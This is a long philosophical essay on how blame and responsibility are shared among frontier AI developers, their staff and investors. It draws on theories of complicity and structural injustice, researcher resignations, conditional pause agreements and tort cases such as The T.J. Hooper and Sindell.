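The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that adding culprits does not reduce anyone's blame. Suppose five dinner guests separately poison their host's soup, each with a lethal dose and each unaware of the others. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/5. If the police then discover a sixth poisoner, each guest's degree falls to 1/6, but none of the first five is any less to blame. How much blame each deserves depends on what they did and why, so a degree of 1/5 does not mean a fifth of some fixed total of blame.

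Money is different because the host's family has lost a definite sum, and the law needs rules for dividing it among several wrongdoers. The formula also accounts for whether each developer could have prevented the disaster alone, which Zimmerman's point leaves out. If all five models were needed, each developer could have prevented it, and the victims can complain that it didn't. If one model would have been enough, the victims lose that complaint, but they can still blame each developer for releasing a model it knew to be dangerous.

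### Do rivals share a project?

Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for joining a collective wrong, regardless of how much difference they make. In his book *Complicity* (2000), he uses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945 as an example. More than a thousand planes took part, and the fire would still have destroyed the city with one bomber fewer, so each airman could say that he had made hardly any difference.

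Kutz thinks each airman was accountable for the destruction anyway, because he intended to do his part in the raid. Even an airman who didn't want the city to burn knew what his squadron was doing and chose to fly with it. On Kutz's view, the navigator of one plane can't dismiss the destruction as other people's doing, though he may deserve less blame than the commanders who planned the attack.

OpenAI's staff plainly share a project, which is to build and sell OpenAI's models. It is much less clear that OpenAI and Anthropic share one, because each company is trying to beat the other rather than doing its part in a common plan.

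People can compete and still do something together. If Rosa and Ravi agree to race their bicycles through a crowded market, each wants to win, but they are staging the race together and each relies on the other to take part. If Ravi hits a shopper, Rosa can't say it had nothing to do with her. On an ordinary working day, they have no such agreement. Each speeds up for fear of losing parcels to the other and might be relieved to see the other slow down.

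AI developers are more like the couriers on a working day. OpenAI did not invite anyone to race, and both Altman and Amodei have asked for a slower pace. A company that would hold back if its rivals did helps keep the race going without intending to.

Kutz also discusses harms without a common plan, such as the damage that millions of drivers do to the atmosphere. He finds accountability harder to establish in these cases, but suggests that drivers may be accountable as participants in a shared way of life. Developers have closer ties than drivers, since they hire one another's researchers and react to one another's releases within weeks. Even so, their shared participation in the race is a weak reason to blame Anthropic for harm done by an OpenAI model. If the two companies lobbied together against a safety rule, Kutz's principle would apply directly to that campaign.

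### Who is complicit inside a company?

Kutz's principle applies much more easily within a company, but it doesn't distinguish well between the chief scientist and the person who orders the office furniture. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin grade complicity, or responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that others commit. Their main factors are how bad the wrong is, what the contributor knew, how central the contribution was, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

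Lepora and Goodin roughly multiply the first three factors and add something for shared purpose. Someone who contributes a great deal to a terrible wrong but has no way of knowing about it is therefore not to blame. Wanting the wrong to succeed may still earn a person some blame, even if they contribute very little. They also think a person can be complicit in a wrong and yet be right, on balance, to contribute to it.

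If a company is justified in building frontier AI, its staff are not complicit in wrongdoing by helping. If it instead wrongly trains a model it can't control, the wrong is equally bad whoever contributed to it, but the other factors that affect blame vary a good deal between contributors.

| | What they know | How central they are | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The plans, the test results and the staff's fears | Can delay or cancel the training run | Helped choose the goal |
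| Capabilities researcher | The model, though perhaps not the strategy | Makes the model more powerful | May want it built, or only the salary |
| Safety researcher | Often the dangers in most detail | Makes the model safer, but perhaps easier to release | Wants to prevent harm |
| Investor | What the company discloses | Supplies money that others might replace | Wants a profit |

The chief executive bears the most blame. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing its models, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks attributed the companies' persistence to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If Marks is right, the people with the most power over the race also tend to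 know most about its dangers. Consistent with this, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Jacob Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). But a chief executive's power doesn't count only against him, because he can also do more than anyone else at the company to make it safer.

Capabilities researchers work directly on what makes a model dangerous, and they are probably more central to the wrong than anyone else outside management. What they know may depend on where they work. Coxon said in his resignation thread, quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand them well. That understanding seems to make Anthropic's researchers more complicit than OpenAI's.

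But never having thought about a danger is a poor excuse. Altman and Amodei both signed a public statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so an OpenAI researcher who has never thought about that risk could easily have done so. Coxon may also be unfair to his former colleagues, since he can't know what thousands of people privately believe, and he says OpenAI's habit of leaking made people there less candid.

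The blame due to safety researchers is the hardest to judge. They reduce the harm a model does, but making it more reliable may also help the company sell it and pay for the next one. Lepora and Goodin discuss a similar problem in the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Some of the killers controlled the camps and took part of the food that aid agencies brought for refugees. Some agencies withdrew because they were helping the killers regroup, while others stayed because the refugees needed the food.

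An aid worker who stayed could see the people she was feeding, but it is harder for a safety researcher to tell whether her work protects anyone. She can check whether the company has ever delayed or changed a model because of what her team found. If it never has, she may be like the ethics teams Frimpong describes, which exist formally but have little influence on decisions.

Investors vary more than any other group in how much they contribute, know and can influence. Someone who put money into Anthropic before it went public helped pay for its computers. Someone who now buys its shares on the stock exchange usually pays another shareholder, and the company receives nothing directly. A teacher whose pension fund holds the shares may not know that she owns any. A fund manager with a large stake knows much more, and can vote against directors or press them about safety.

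Many employees are also investors, because they receive shares as part of their pay. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, and the discussion turned to whether such shares bias people. One Anthropic employee commented under the essay that his shares didn't affect his decisions much, and that the good he could do with the money was worth it. He may be right about himself, but people with a financial interest in a question are rarely good judges of how much that interest influences them.

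### Leaving and staying

Coxon was a capabilities researcher who worked on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, since people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

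The developer interviewed in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) talked to many colleagues before leaving and found that they broadly agreed with him about the risks. He said they stayed because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation". They had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to keep working and make their own work as safe as possible, even if there was a decent chance of the whole thing getting out of control.

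These colleagues seem to have accepted the replacement argument without checking whether it was true of them. Some may have been right that quitting would change nothing, but they could also stay and object. Coxon ended his thread by asking whether researchers should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Some had already called for change in July, when, Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting, but a letter with that many signatures is harder to ignore than one resignation.

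Coxon doesn't exempt himself. Asked in the same interview whether he regretted his work, he said "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. On Lepora and Goodin's account, that matters because his blame depends on what he knew at the time. But it only partly excuses him, since his own chief executive had signed the statement on extinction by about then.

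Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers he knows want to do what is right for the world but feel that their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if the companies stop, and the researchers may take part in enormous harm if the companies continue.

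Benton doesn't accuse Anthropic of being worse than its rivals. He thinks its incidents have been less severe partly because of luck, and that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. But he describes AI as "technology that we are choosing to build", so he doesn't treat competitive pressure as a reason to carry on as before. He thinks the public won't demand restraint while it can't see what happens inside the companies. He hopes to change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible. This should appeal to people who blame the race, because Benton is trying to change the conditions that produce it.

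Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, stayed at the company. He backed Coxon's warning and put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he also admitted Anthropic had no plan so far for aligning a superintelligence and no clear prospect of getting one in time. He thinks present risks are low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. That gives him some reason to keep working on the problem while there is time, but it doesn't explain why he should do so at a company that is bringing the later risks closer.

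Hubinger's other public comments suggest two answers. The first is that he believes in the company. In an undated comment, he called Anthropic "very good" and said that its founders had altruistic intentions, though he asked readers to bear in mind that he works there. The second is that his job is unusual. In *evhub's Shortform*, posted under his username on the forum LessWrong, he said that one of his team's core responsibilities was to find places where Anthropic might be making a mistake about safety. He asked readers for criticism and said they could even suggest that the company shut down, though he noted that he had heard that suggestion before.

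One commenter praised the team's research but doubted that it would challenge the core beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. That is a fair worry about any internal critic, because a team may be free to report that a safety method fails and still find it very hard to report that the company shouldn't exist.

Hubinger's case also shows how someone can be useful by staying. paddo argues that Coxon's thread spread so widely because people who still worked at the companies confirmed it. A critic can put one person's resignation down to a grudge, but the warning was much harder to dismiss once Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the same company, said it was correct. His agreement would have counted for less if he had resigned a year earlier.

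Hubinger knows about as much as anyone and seems to share the company's purpose, both of which count against him on Lepora and Goodin's scale if that purpose is wrong. In his favour, he spends at least part of his time looking for the company's mistakes, and he told the public about the danger when keeping quiet would have been easier. He still needs a strong reason to help a company that he thinks has no adequate plan. The best reason would be evidence that his team has changed what Anthropic does.

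### Bengio's letter

A month after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He says he isn't judging those who stay. He grants that they have "real reasons to continue", especially access to far more information and resources than the public has. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved.

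Bengio refuses to judge the companies' employees, but he still urges those who truly prioritise safety to leave. He thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He can believe that these employees ought to go without blaming them for having stayed until now, since a duty need not rest on past fault. It will be harder to withhold blame from those who read his letter, agree with it and stay for the money.

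He is less forgiving towards executives. He accepts that shareholders, profit and their belief in a race constrain them, but he rejects the argument that each company must get there first because only it will use the technology morally, since he thinks no company or country is prepared to build AI safely. He also thinks the heads of the companies have not acted like people who believe they have a choice. A chief executive has much more power to act on doubts than a safety researcher who shares them, so it makes sense to expect more from the executive.

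The main objection to Bengio's advice is that the company would replace the people who follow it with others who worry less. The older chemist makes the same argument to George, but it is stronger for safety staff because they are trying to make the product less dangerous. If everyone like Benton and Hubinger left, fewer people inside would notice a bad decision or tell the public about it. Shaya Zarkesh's experience suggests a limit to this argument. He left Anthropic after finding how hard it was to justify any decision there that might make the company fall behind.

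Bengio also replies that these people could do more good elsewhere. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has an interest in recruiting his competitors' staff. A researcher who leaves also has somewhere to go, so on Jonathan Glover's way of counting, whatever she achieves at LawZero or METR is a further reason to leave.

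### The physicist who left Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar decision during the Second World War. A Pole working in Britain, he joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb and thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using it. By his account, he was shocked that March to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in the year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb programme, and he left.

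In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat described why other scientists stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether the theory was right before they debated how the bomb should be used. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

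Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow the project. It might have had more influence if his colleagues had known why he left, but security officers had a file accusing him of spying. Although he could show that much of it was false, he agreed not to discuss his reasons and let people think he was worried about his wife in Poland. News of Coxon's resignation, by contrast, reached tens of millions of people within a day. Rotblat had his influence later, through decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

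Rotblat's reason for taking part depended on one rival, so he could tell it had gone when that rival stopped. AI researchers who stay because someone worse might win have no such clear signal, because there are several rivals and nobody expects them all to give up. To avoid staying out of habit, a researcher would have to decide in advance what else would change her mind, such as evidence that a competitor had become as careful as her own employer, or that her employer had overruled its safety team to keep its lead.

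## Can everyone be responsible while nobody is at fault?

Yoshua Bengio urges safety researchers to leave the frontier companies but does not blame them for having stayed. "All are guilty, none are at fault" is most defensible as a similar claim about the whole race. On this reading, the structure of the race frees developers from blame, but everyone involved still has a forward-looking responsibility to help change it.

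### Who is guilty and who is responsible

In *Collective Responsibility*, Hannah Arendt (1987) says that people can be responsible for things they have not done, but that guilt belongs only to those who did the deed. She recalls that the cry "We are all guilty" sounded noble in postwar Germany but helped to clear the people who really were guilty. As she puts it, "Where all are guilty, nobody is." She is harsher in her 1969 essay on violence, where she calls confessions of collective guilt "the best possible safeguard against the discovery of culprits" (quoted in WIST, 2021).

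For Arendt, this wider responsibility comes from belonging to a community. *Political Responsibility in the Construction of the Public Realm* (Sánchez Muñoz, 2009) explains that a new government takes on responsibility for what its predecessors did, good and bad. Only someone who belonged to no community, such as a stateless refugee, would be free of this responsibility. This account fits citizens better than developers. An American who has never worked in AI may share responsibility for what her government lets AI companies do. But OpenAI trains its own models, so it can't treat its part in the race as something others did in its name.

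In *The Prophets* (1962), the rabbi and philosopher Abraham Joshua Heschel wrote almost the reverse of the slogan: "Few are guilty, but all are responsible" (WIST, 2010). He repeated the thought in a 1972 essay on why he had joined the peace movement, adding that indifference to evil is worse than evil itself (reproduced in Evolve's *All Are Responsible*). Heschel wanted to rouse bystanders without excusing the guilty. Anyone who uses his formula to clear AI developers has to explain why the developers are not among the guilty few.

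### Sandy's search for a home

The political theorist Iris Marion Young developed the most influential account of responsibility without blame. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), she imagines Sandy, a single mother of two whose apartment building is about to become condominiums. Sandy works in a suburban mall and commutes more than three hours a day by bus. She can't afford the few apartments near the mall, so she spends her savings on a car and finds a small place 45 minutes' drive away. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has, and she faces homelessness.

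Sandy has done nothing wrong, and it is hard to find anyone else who has. The owner was entitled to sell the building, the people who want to live in the city centre are entitled to buy there, and the agent who helped her search went out of his way to be kind. But a housing market like this one predictably leaves some people without a home, so her trouble is not bad luck either. Young calls this structural injustice, which arises when social processes put large groups of people at risk of domination or deprivation while giving others power or plenty.

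Young contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility. Under what she calls the liability model, people look for someone whose voluntary and informed act caused the harm, usually to punish them or make them pay. Finding a culprit tends to clear everyone else. The model also treats the harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state, but Sandy's problem is normal in the housing market.

Her alternative, the social connection model, gives a duty to everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process, including victims such as Sandy. They share the duty and can fulfil it only by acting together. People have a good deal of choice about how to carry it out. But Young agrees with the philosopher Robert Goodin that carrying out a responsibility means aiming at a result, so someone can follow all the rules and still not have done enough.

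The AI race resembles Young's examples in that it exposes billions of people to a danger they never agreed to, while a few companies profit. Tempels, Blok and Verweij apply her model to another competitive industry in *Injustice in Food-Related Public Health Problems*. They argue that food and drink companies have a responsibility to address the structural injustices behind diet-related disease, in addition to their ordinary duty not to do harm.

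### What each participant owes

If everyone who contributes has a duty, nearly everyone seems to be responsible for nearly everything. Young replies that people have different degrees of responsibility, and she offers four guides for working them out. A review of *Responsibility for Justice*, the book she left unfinished at her death, describes the guides as power, privilege, interest and collective ability. The table applies them to the AI race.

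| | Someone who uses a chatbot | Small firm that builds on others' models | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | One customer among millions | Can change supplier | Sets its own pace and influences its rivals' |
| Privilege | Has a useful tool | Earns revenue, perhaps from a single product | Earns large revenues and can afford some delay |
| Interest | Bears the risk and gains little from the race | Gains from better models but shares the risk | Profits from its lead but shares the risk |
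| Collective ability | Has to organise strangers | Can work through a trade association | Has only a handful of rivals to persuade |

Power is the clearest difference. A customer who cancels a subscription hardly affects the race, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each taken steps that the other then followed. Privilege matters because, in Young's view, those who benefit from a structure can usually adapt to change without serious hardship. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks with no visible damage, but a start-up whose only product depends on the newest model might not survive a long halt.

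Young treats interest differently, giving victims a share of the duty because they have the most to gain from change and often understand the problem best. She also observes that the people with the most power to change a structure often have the most interest in preserving it. A developer's profits therefore don't reduce what it owes, but they give everyone else a reason to put pressure on it. That pressure is probably the main thing most users of AI can contribute.

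Collective ability also gives the developers more responsibility. Sandy's neighbours would have to find one another before they could act, while the heads of the leading AI companies are few enough to meet in one room. Antitrust law limits what they may agree there, but it doesn't stop them from asking a government to convene the meeting. On Young's account, then, a frontier developer owes far more than a consumer or a small firm.

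*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having this kind of responsibility. The AI race shows why participation might not be necessary. Suppose Anthropic sold its computers and left the race. If only participants had the duty, Anthropic would then owe nothing, even though it had helped speed up its rivals and its executives still had influence in Washington. It seems more plausible that some of the duty would remain. The paper therefore challenges Young's account of who has the duty, but it gives developers no reason to think they owe less.

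### A model built for millions of people

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) designed her model for harms that result from "the participation of thousands or millions of people". Nobody can say which home buyer's choice raised Sandy's rent, and most of the buyers have never thought about people like her. By contrast, only a handful of well-known companies train frontier models, and investigators could often trace a dangerous model to the company that built it. The companies' executives have also described the danger in public. Even the idea that developers are following accepted rules fits poorly, since there are few rules for frontier AI and the developers have helped to shape them.

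Young meant her model to leave room for blame where there is a culprit. She says landlords who neglect their buildings deserve blame. Sandy's old building was falling apart, so her landlord may be to blame for its condition, though not for the city's housing shortage. A developer could likewise be to blame for releasing a model it had not tested properly, even if it is not to blame for the existence of the race.

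Young's discussion of sweatshops is even closer to the AI case. The factory owners say they are barely solvent and can't afford better conditions because competitors would undercut them. Young thinks this is one reason for states to enforce minimum standards, so that decent employers need not fear losing business to worse ones. But she also says managers who put productivity above workers' health are liable for the harm. If a struggling factory doesn't escape blame in her model, it is hard to see how a leading AI company that put speed above safety could.

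In *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2013), the philosophers Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli suspect that some people are at fault even in Sandy's case. They trace her situation largely to political leaders, who decide how much to spend on social housing and whether investors may leave homes empty. They also think Young makes liability look too narrow by relying on a version of the but-for test. Under the sufficient-set test, many people can be liable for the same harm, and blaming one of them doesn't clear the others.

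McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, keeps Young's idea of structural injustice but pays more attention to power. She argues that structures give people incentives but don't determine what they do, and that the powerful have more "elbow room" than others. She calls an injustice pure if everyone is so constrained that they can hardly avoid taking part, and nobody intends the result. It is avoidable if powerful people could foresee and change it but don't, and deliberate if they keep it going to profit from it.

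Young presents Sandy's situation as close to a pure injustice, but McKeown classes it as avoidable because landlords could charge less and evict fewer people, and governments could do much more. McKeown cites a legal aid programme in the South Bronx that prevented eviction in 86% of its cases between 2005 and 2008. Sweatshops are her example of a deliberate injustice, because she thinks clothing multinationals use lobbying and lax codes of conduct to keep labour cheap.

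The AI race is not a pure injustice in this sense. Developers foresaw its dangers, and governments could restrain it by law. The leading companies could probably slow it a lot if they acted together, though one company alone can change it only a little. The race is therefore partly avoidable for a single developer, which is answerable for the part it could change.

If a company blocked safety rules to protect its lead, the injustice would become deliberate on its part. But motives are hard to establish, and the philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi objects that McKeown's account doesn't analyse intention enough. A company may oppose a bill because the bill is badly drafted or because the company wants to stay ahead, and its lobbying might look much the same either way. One way to tell the difference is to ask the company which version of the bill it would support.

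### When an unmet duty becomes a fault

Young thought that people who do nothing about a structural injustice deserve criticism but not blame. In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies that someone who has a duty to help and lets the time for helping pass is then "guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". A developer might start out blameless for the race and become blameworthy by never trying to change it.

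Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, defends Young against the charge of contradiction. Young's kind of responsibility could apply only to what still lies ahead, just as "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday. But Smyth doubts that people could use such a concept. Anyone who cares about Sandy will feel some guilt or shame at having failed her, and people who hear moral criticism will feel blamed whatever the critic calls it.

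Smyth shows that Young's position is consistent, but Nussbaum's objection is still persuasive. On Peter Strawson's account, we resent people who show too little regard for others. A company that for years neglects an easy way to make everyone safer gives us good evidence that it has too little regard for them. We would be blaming it for neglecting its duty, not for the existence of the race, so a company that joined late and started work on the problem at once would not be to blame.

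It can be hard to say when someone has failed a duty as open-ended as Young's. A developer that has done nothing this month may be planning something for the next. But some opportunities to act come at a specific time, as when a legislature votes on a bill or a rival proposes a common limit and waits for an answer. If a developer lets such a chance pass without a good reason, its critics can point to when it failed.

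Barry and Ferracioli add that a model of responsibility without blame gives people a reason to delay. If a company is never blamed for what it failed to do in the past, it loses nothing by leaving the work until later. The model may also be unfair. They imagine a country that can't afford to improve working conditions because it has wasted its money, and ask why more prudent countries should then pay a larger share. In the AI race, a developer that put all its resources into speed could likewise say it had nobody available to work on inspections, and leave that work to its more careful rivals.

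### Does blame do any good?

Young had practical reasons for avoiding the language of blame. People who feel accused usually defend themselves by making excuses or blaming someone else. Both are especially easy in a structural injustice, because most of those involved do face constraints and other people are responsible too. Young feared that blame would divide the people who needed to cooperate.

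Barry and Ferracioli reply that blame has sometimes brought people together. Campaigners against sweatshops accused companies such as Nike, and consumers who wore Nike shoes felt they should do something. Barry and Ferracioli suspect that sweatshops attract more attention than severe poverty partly because the public can see who is to blame for sweatshops.

Smyth thinks that a movement without guilt, shame or pride would have little to motivate it. He discusses four ways of avoiding responsibility that Young herself identified. People say that outside forces leave them no choice, that their own part makes no difference, that they have more immediate duties, or that the problem is someone else's job. Smyth suggests that people say these things to avoid feeling guilty. AI developers can make versions of all four claims by citing, respectively, their rivals, the replacement argument, their shareholders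 and the government. Some of these claims may be true, but a company that makes all four probably already feels accused.

Young's worry is most convincing when the companies blame one another. Anthropic and OpenAI will find it harder to agree on limits if each tells the public that the other can't be trusted. The worry is less convincing when journalists and voters do the blaming, because they don't have to negotiate with anyone and may get more from the companies by criticising them. Her worry is also about whether blame is useful, not whether it is deserved. An executive might deserve blame even if it made him more stubborn.

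### Promising to stop if others do

A developer that can't end the race alone can still promise to stop if its rivals stop too. Suppose two developers each sign a promise that takes effect only when both have signed and inspectors have started work. If one refuses, the other can go on racing and has lost nothing. In a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, both would rather stop together than race together, so signing can only help. A developer that says it would stop if its rivals did too therefore has no good reason to refuse to sign.

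The harder problem is making sure that both developers keep an agreement to hold back. In the LessWrong model, trust would be enough at a 20% danger, because the game is then a stag hunt. At a 5% danger, a developer could gain 0.50 by racing in secret while its rival held back. Suppose that if inspectors catch it, both go back to racing and it gets −0.45. To deter cheating, inspectors would then need at least a 0.50/0.95, or about 53%, chance of catching it. A fine would reduce the chance they need.

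Developers can prepare for inspection before any agreement exists. A company can let outsiders check its work, as with the embedded evaluators of 2026, and help pay for research into how inspectors could monitor a rival's data centres without learning its trade secrets. It can also disclose more. Disclosing pretraining losses is a start, but rivals also need to know about powerful models that a company uses internally and hasn't released, because fear of such models could undermine an agreement.

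A promise between companies won't bind a newcomer, so developers should also support binding rules. If a company says it would be more careful but fears that others would undercut it, it should welcome a law that makes them all more careful, for the same reason that Young's decent factory owner should welcome minimum labour standards. The company should say which bills it would accept and use some of its influence to get one of them passed.

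It should also not lobby against such rules, directly or through trade associations and political groups it funds. If it opposes a bill, it should explain what would make the bill acceptable. Under Young's model, each company can choose which of these to concentrate on, since a company with good contacts in government may achieve more there than by funding research. But because the duty aims at a result, a company that has published an open letter and seen nothing change has to try something else.

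### Is the promise sincere?

A conditional promise doesn't bind the person who makes it if the condition will never come true. Rosa could say that she will stop at red lights as soon as every courier in the country does, and go on running them for the rest of her career. We can test whether she means it by imagining that the other couriers accept her terms tomorrow. If the promise is sincere, she will have to stop on a definite day, and someone else will be able to tell whether she has. We can also look at what she has done to get them to accept. If she has never spoken to Ravi about it, she probably doesn't want him to say yes.

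Rosa's response when her condition is nearly met is even more revealing. Suppose Ravi announces that he will stop at red lights from Monday. If Rosa says on Sunday that she also needs a promise from the couriers in the next town, her original condition was probably an excuse.

A demanding condition can be sincere. If one reckless courier could take everybody's work, Rosa has good reason to insist that he join. An American developer may likewise have good reason to refuse to halt unless its Chinese competitors do, if they are close enough behind to take the lead. But it should say how close it thinks they are and what evidence of a halt would satisfy it. It should also press its government to negotiate with China. A company that cites China as a reason not to stop and then argues against talks makes its own condition less likely to be met.

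OpenAI's 2018 charter does badly on this test. It promised to stop competing with a rival project that was careful enough and close enough to success, but it named no outside judge of either condition. Anthropic's current promise to match its competitors' precautions is more specific. But Anthropic would still decide whether its competitors' evidence was good enough, and one careless competitor would release it from the promise.

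Pachocki's proposal for common limits would let outsiders compare the measurements. Its weakness is that each developer would decide for itself when it understood its models well enough to pass a limit. OpenAI could make the proposal much more convincing by naming an independent body to decide this and agreeing to accept its verdict, provided its main rivals did the same.

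## How do courts and regulators assign responsibility in competitive industries?

Judges already rule independently on whether companies in other competitive industries are responsible for harm. These companies have often argued that everyone in the industry did the same, that nobody could prove whose product caused the harm, or that a competitor would have done the same if they had not.

Judges rule only on legal liability, but they have to explain their rulings, and some of their reasons also apply to moral blame.

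### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928, the tugs Montrose and T. J. Hooper left Virginia for New York, towing barges loaded with coal. Two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast forecasts of bad weather the day before the storm, and other tugs took shelter, but neither the Montrose nor the Hooper had a working radio. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), tried in the Southern District of New York, the cargo owners argued that the lack of working radios made the tugs unseaworthy.

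The trial judge agreed, partly because he thought that nearly all coastal tugs carried radios. On appeal, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found that only one towing company supplied radios, but he upheld the ruling because a suitable set was cheap, fairly reliable and gave the barges a great deal of protection. Hand wrote that a whole trade could be too slow to adopt such a device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

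Hand still thought custom was relevant, since what most people in a trade do is usually sensible. A developer that tests its models as thoroughly as its rivals therefore has some evidence that it took reasonable care. But that evidence is weaker in a race. If every developer has cut its testing for fear of falling behind, the common practice shows what they thought they could get away with rather than what they had learned about preventing accidents.

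Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the resulting loss, *L*. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $50 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing would prevent an expected loss of $100 million, so skipping it is negligent under this formula.

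If the developer would also lose $80 million in profits to a rival during that month, its total burden is $130 million, and skipping the test no longer looks negligent. But the rival gains much of what the developer loses, so the cost to society is far smaller than $130 million. Economists who use Hand's formula generally count costs to society, so on their reading pressure from rivals hardly lowers the standard of care.

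Hand's rule covers only precautions that exist and are worth their cost, and nobody yet has a reliable method for aligning a superintelligence. A court could not fault a developer for failing to use such a method, though it might fault the developer for going ahead without one. The ruling also doesn't show that the tugs' owner was a bad man. Someone who follows the habits of a whole trade may deserve less blame than someone who invents a dangerous shortcut, even if both have to pay for the damage.

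### Two hunters and two hundred drug makers

Charles Summers was hunting with two other men in November 1945 when both fired at a quail in his direction and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both men had been careless, but only one had fired that pellet. Summers could not prove which one, so he would get nothing if he had to prove it.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third man, and it was unclear whose pellet had injured him. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, and since neither could show that the pellet was not his, both were liable for the whole injury. The judges thought it fairer for the two careless men to bear the uncertainty than for the man they had endangered to bear it. The case differs from the overdetermined killing that Derek Parfit discusses, in which each bullet would have been enough to kill, because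 one of the two hunters had injured nobody.

Courts had a harder time assigning responsibility among the makers of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed from the 1940s to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters born from these pregnancies later developed cancer. Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took decades earlier. About 200 companies had made DES, and she had sued only a few, so perhaps none of the defendants had harmed her.

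In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court voted four to three to let her claim go ahead. If she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would pay the same share of her damages as it had of the market, unless it proved it had not made the pills, a rule called market-share liability.

Suppose each victim has lost $1 million and the four makers in court together have 90% of the market. The market shares in the table are invented.

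| Maker | Market share | Pays each victim | Pays 1,000 victims | Victims its pills probably harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $400,000 | $400 million | 400 |
| B | 25% | $250,000 | $250 million | 250 |
| C | 15% | $150,000 | $150 million | 150 |
| D | 10% | $100,000 | $100 million | 100 |
| Others, not in court | 10% | Nothing | Nothing | 100 |

In any one case the result is almost certainly wrong, since three of the four makers pay a woman they never harmed. But over 1,000 cases, each maker pays about what it would have paid if each woman's pills could have been traced to their maker. Each victim receives $900,000. The Supreme Court of California confirmed in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that she cannot collect the missing $100,000 from the makers she sued. She could not have sued D alone either, because the same court held in *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) that 10%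 was not a substantial share of the market.

The Sindell majority refused to treat the drug makers as partners in a common plan merely because they sold the same drug and relied on one another's tests. Similarly, two AI developers racing each other are not conspirators in law just because they copy each other.

Market-share liability suits identical products, which AI systems are not. Suppose developer A has 60% of the market for AI agents and developer B has 40%, but B's agents cause accidents three times as often per task. For every 60 accidents that A's agents cause, B's cause 120. A's agents cause a third of the accidents, but A would pay 60% of the damages. This method would make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones, which would strengthen the incentive to cut corners.

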